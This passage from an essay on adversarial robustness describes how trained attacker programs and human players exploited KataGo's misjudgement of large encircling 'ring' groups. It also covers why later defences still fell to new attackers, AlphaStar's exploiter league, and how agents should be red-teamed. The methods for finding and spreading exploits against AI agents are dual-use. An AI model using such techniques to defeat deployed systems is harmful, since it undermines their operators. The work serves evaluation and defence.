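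The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single rating per player cannot represent these results. A scale that put KataGo far above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker, would predict that the attacker almost never beats KataGo.

KataGo's own estimates were not a useful warning either. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this only one move before it lost the ring. Kahneman and Klein's caution about experts' confidence also applies to KataGo, since it was most confident in positions it misjudged completely.

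People could use the attack without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports 14 wins in 15 games. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never practised against. But people who understood the attack beat both programs and several others.

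This complicates the dispute about tacit knowledge. A teacher can explain to a novice in a few sentences how to deal with the ring. KataGo had not learned this from self-play, although its judgement was far better overall and self-play had taught it a great deal that nobody can put into words.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended network. Using a slightly different ring, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 positions a move.

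Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks and added two of their own. For the first, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

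The researchers trained new attackers against every defended program. The table shows how often those attackers won when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research institute, FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more examples of attacks | 56% |
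| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't rank the defences. The May 2024 network probably wasn't easier to beat than the December one. But every defence failed against some new version of the ring, including the vision transformer, so the convolutional network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is. A program that only plays an opponent with the same tendencies may never need to build or attack a large ring.

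Another attacker found a different weakness in the December network. It set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, enough for superhuman play. Training it took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The nine-round experiment is the most useful one for benchmark designers. Each defender quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on, and it also beat the earlier ones. Testing the final defender against those eight attackers would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. A new attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions a move, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. A published set of attacks will go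 out of date in the same way as soon as developers train on it.

The defences did help. The same new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions a move, and further training stopped helping. Making attacks harder may be enough when nobody has much to gain from them, but it is less reassuring for an agent that defends a bank or one that has no time to search.

### Shin Jin-seo's series in July 2026

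Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won the deciding game of his series against KataGo on 21 July 2026. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (5 September 2026) reported that this made him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier with the ring. Shin had also won a game on 19 July, which 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls the first win over KataGo in an official game.

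Shin played with a two-stone handicap, placing two stones before KataGo's first move. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts this head start at 18.5 points. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. He then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

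Shin didn't use the ring. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that in the second game Shin chose one of the largest known opening sequences, which fills a corner of the board and leaves less room for a comeback. KataGo's calculations rated the sequence as very hard for an opponent to follow, but Shin had memorised it, partly from KataGo's own analysis. In the third game he gave up about seven points of his lead, much of it deliberately, to get simpler positions.

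Morse thinks that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging who stood better at the end of a sequence. This is one teacher's opinion, but it fits the finding that AlphaGo Zero's first response was already very strong when researchers switched off its search.

The series is weak evidence of how exploitable KataGo is, because the head start could account for the wins. Morse estimates that professionals win about 10% of casual games against FineArt, another strong program, when they get the same two stones and a minute a move. At those odds, a player would win at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time. Shin's chance of winning each game was therefore probably higher than 10%, but his skill, his five hours and KataGo's settings could each explain the difference. KataGo also played without its handicap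 mode, which makes it take more risks against a weaker opponent.

Morse also says that the ring no longer works against KataGo, because its developers have trained it on the positions it used to misjudge. He may be right about the familiar versions of the ring. But people said similar things about earlier networks until somebody trained a new attacker. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Morse expects that KataGo has many other weaknesses that are harder for people to understand.

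### AlphaStar's league and OpenAI Five's public matches

Developers can make the search for weaknesses part of training, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, its *StarCraft II* agent (Vinyals et al., 2019). AlphaStar trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents trained to beat all the others. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, so they could specialise in a single trick that worked. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The main agents therefore had to learn to beat both kinds of exploiter, which a program that plays only itself never has to do.

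In January 2019 an earlier version of DeepMind's AlphaStar lost a live game to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who had lost 5–0 to its predecessors. He kept flying a transport with a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army home to deal with them, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

The final version of AlphaStar reached the game's top league and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played anonymously, so its opponents couldn't study it. These games are good evidence that it could cope with a wide range of human strategies, but they reveal little about what a prepared opponent could do. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's, which need more computing power, may be more robust than plain self-play. Running their kind of attack on a league-trained agent would test this.

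OpenAI came closer to such a test by letting the public play its *Dota 2* agent, OpenAI Five, for four days in April 2019. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. A win rate this high doesn't rule out a reliable way to beat the agent that few people have found. An evaluator would want to know whether the winning teams could do it again, and whether other teams could copy them.

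In 2017, a simpler OpenAI agent that played one-on-one beat top professionals. Some players then found that they could lure away the computer-controlled soldiers it relied on, a tactic it couldn't handle, and others copied them. Four days may not have been long enough for players to find and spread a similar tactic against OpenAI Five, which controlled a team of five.

### Are human experts harder to exploit?

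Experience seems to help people see through deception. In 2006, Jackson, Warren and Abernethy showed rugby players video clips of a runner changing direction, sometimes after a fake, and asked which way he would go. The fakes fooled skilled players less than they fooled novices. This fits the field researchers' view that an expert's expectations offer some protection against feints. But the runners had never studied the people watching them, so this too was a fixed test.

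Noticing that something is unusual doesn't guarantee a good response to it. In the first game of his series, Shin saw KataGo play a very strange third move. Morse recounts that Shin took this as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him. He played too defensively, later felt he had to attack to make up for it, and lost. Shin had apparently misread the move, since KataGo wasn't using its handicap mode. Morse says that the slight randomness in KataGo's search could in theory have produced the move, but considers this extremely unlikely, so the move remains unexplained. The fire captain in the overheated room could leave without knowing why the fire didn't match his expectations, but a player in the middle of a game has to decide what the mismatch means.

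An opponent can also exploit an expert's respect for its skill. 羊城晚报 observes that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human players tend to assume it has already worked out what comes next. A program with a strong reputation could therefore get away with a bad move if the move looked deliberate.

The amateurs' wins against the KataGo attacker aren't good evidence that people are harder to exploit than KataGo, because the attacker had trained against KataGo, not against them. Morse argues that anyone who searched for mistakes by Shin or another human player would also find plenty. Nobody has searched for a winning strategy through continuous play against a grandmaster who couldn't learn from the games, so we don't know what a fair comparison would show.

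I think this reply is right about what the evidence can prove, but it leaves out two differences that matter to anyone deploying an agent.

People learn between games. Shin changed his approach within two days of losing, whereas a frozen network would keep falling for the same trick. An agent that keeps learning while in use would narrow this gap, although an opponent might then try to teach it bad habits. Copies of an agent also share every weakness, so a feint that fools one robot goalkeeper will fool every copy of it, while human goalkeepers differ enough that the same feint may fool one and not another.

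Researchers could make the comparison fairer by attacking a model of a person. The Maia networks imitate chess players of a given strength, and a similar network trained on one player's games could stand in for that player during the thousands of games an attacker needs. The researchers would then try the attack on the real player. Success would show that experts have exploitable habits that ordinary play doesn't reveal, but failure might only mean that the imitation was poor.

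### What an adequate adversarial evaluation would include

An evaluator should train new attackers after the developer has finished the agent, and keep them from the developer until the test is over. The attackers need to be able to practise against the agent, because real opponents often can, but they should be able to do only what a real opponent could do. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a stronger attacker, which deletes some of the agent's available actions in simplified poker and other games. This could be a good model of someone jamming a drone's controls, but not of a poker player, who can't remove an opponent's actions.

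One attacker isn't enough. Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from an early version that hadn't yet learned the ring, and one of these found the trick with the two stones. An evaluator could also search for many different failures at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method for this called MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an attacker. Human experts should also get the records of any successful attack, because they may be able to simplify it or use it against other agents, as they did with the ring.

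The evaluator also needs controls to show what caused a failure. *When Actions Disappear* compared its attacker with one that deleted actions at random. The chosen deletions did 2.2 times as much damage in a small version of the game and 4.8 times as much in a large one, so the harm came mostly from picking the right moments. Defences need controls too, because a defence can itself do damage. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI coding agents attack and defend a simulated self-driving car over eight generations. The car had to cover 60 metres of empty road. It arrived in 18 of 40 trials, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in six. An overcautious defence might have caused some of the slow trips, but the driving study had only one trial without an attack, at the start. A second study, with a walking robot, also tested the defence without an attack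 and the attack without a defence. An evaluator needs both tests to separate the effects of the attack from those of the defence.

Evaluators should report results as a curve across levels of attacker effort, because a single win rate depends on how hard the attacker tried. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much compute an attacker needs to beat the agent reliably, and how much the agent can protect itself by using more compute during play. When testing a fast agent, evaluators should set its compute to what the real deadline allows. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether an agent makes game-losing blunders that a person wouldn't. Human experts could judge this by playing on from the positions where the agent went wrong.

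An agent that beats these attackers every time could still lose to one that nobody has trained yet. The report should therefore state who attacked the agent, what access they had and how long they attacked it.

For a robot goalkeeper, the evaluator could recruit several good penalty takers and give each one recordings of the robot, a simulator to practise in and a few hundred real kicks. The change in save rate between each taker's first and last kicks would matter more than the overall save rate. A human keeper should face the same takers with the same preparation, in short sessions to avoid fatigue, and should be free to study them too.
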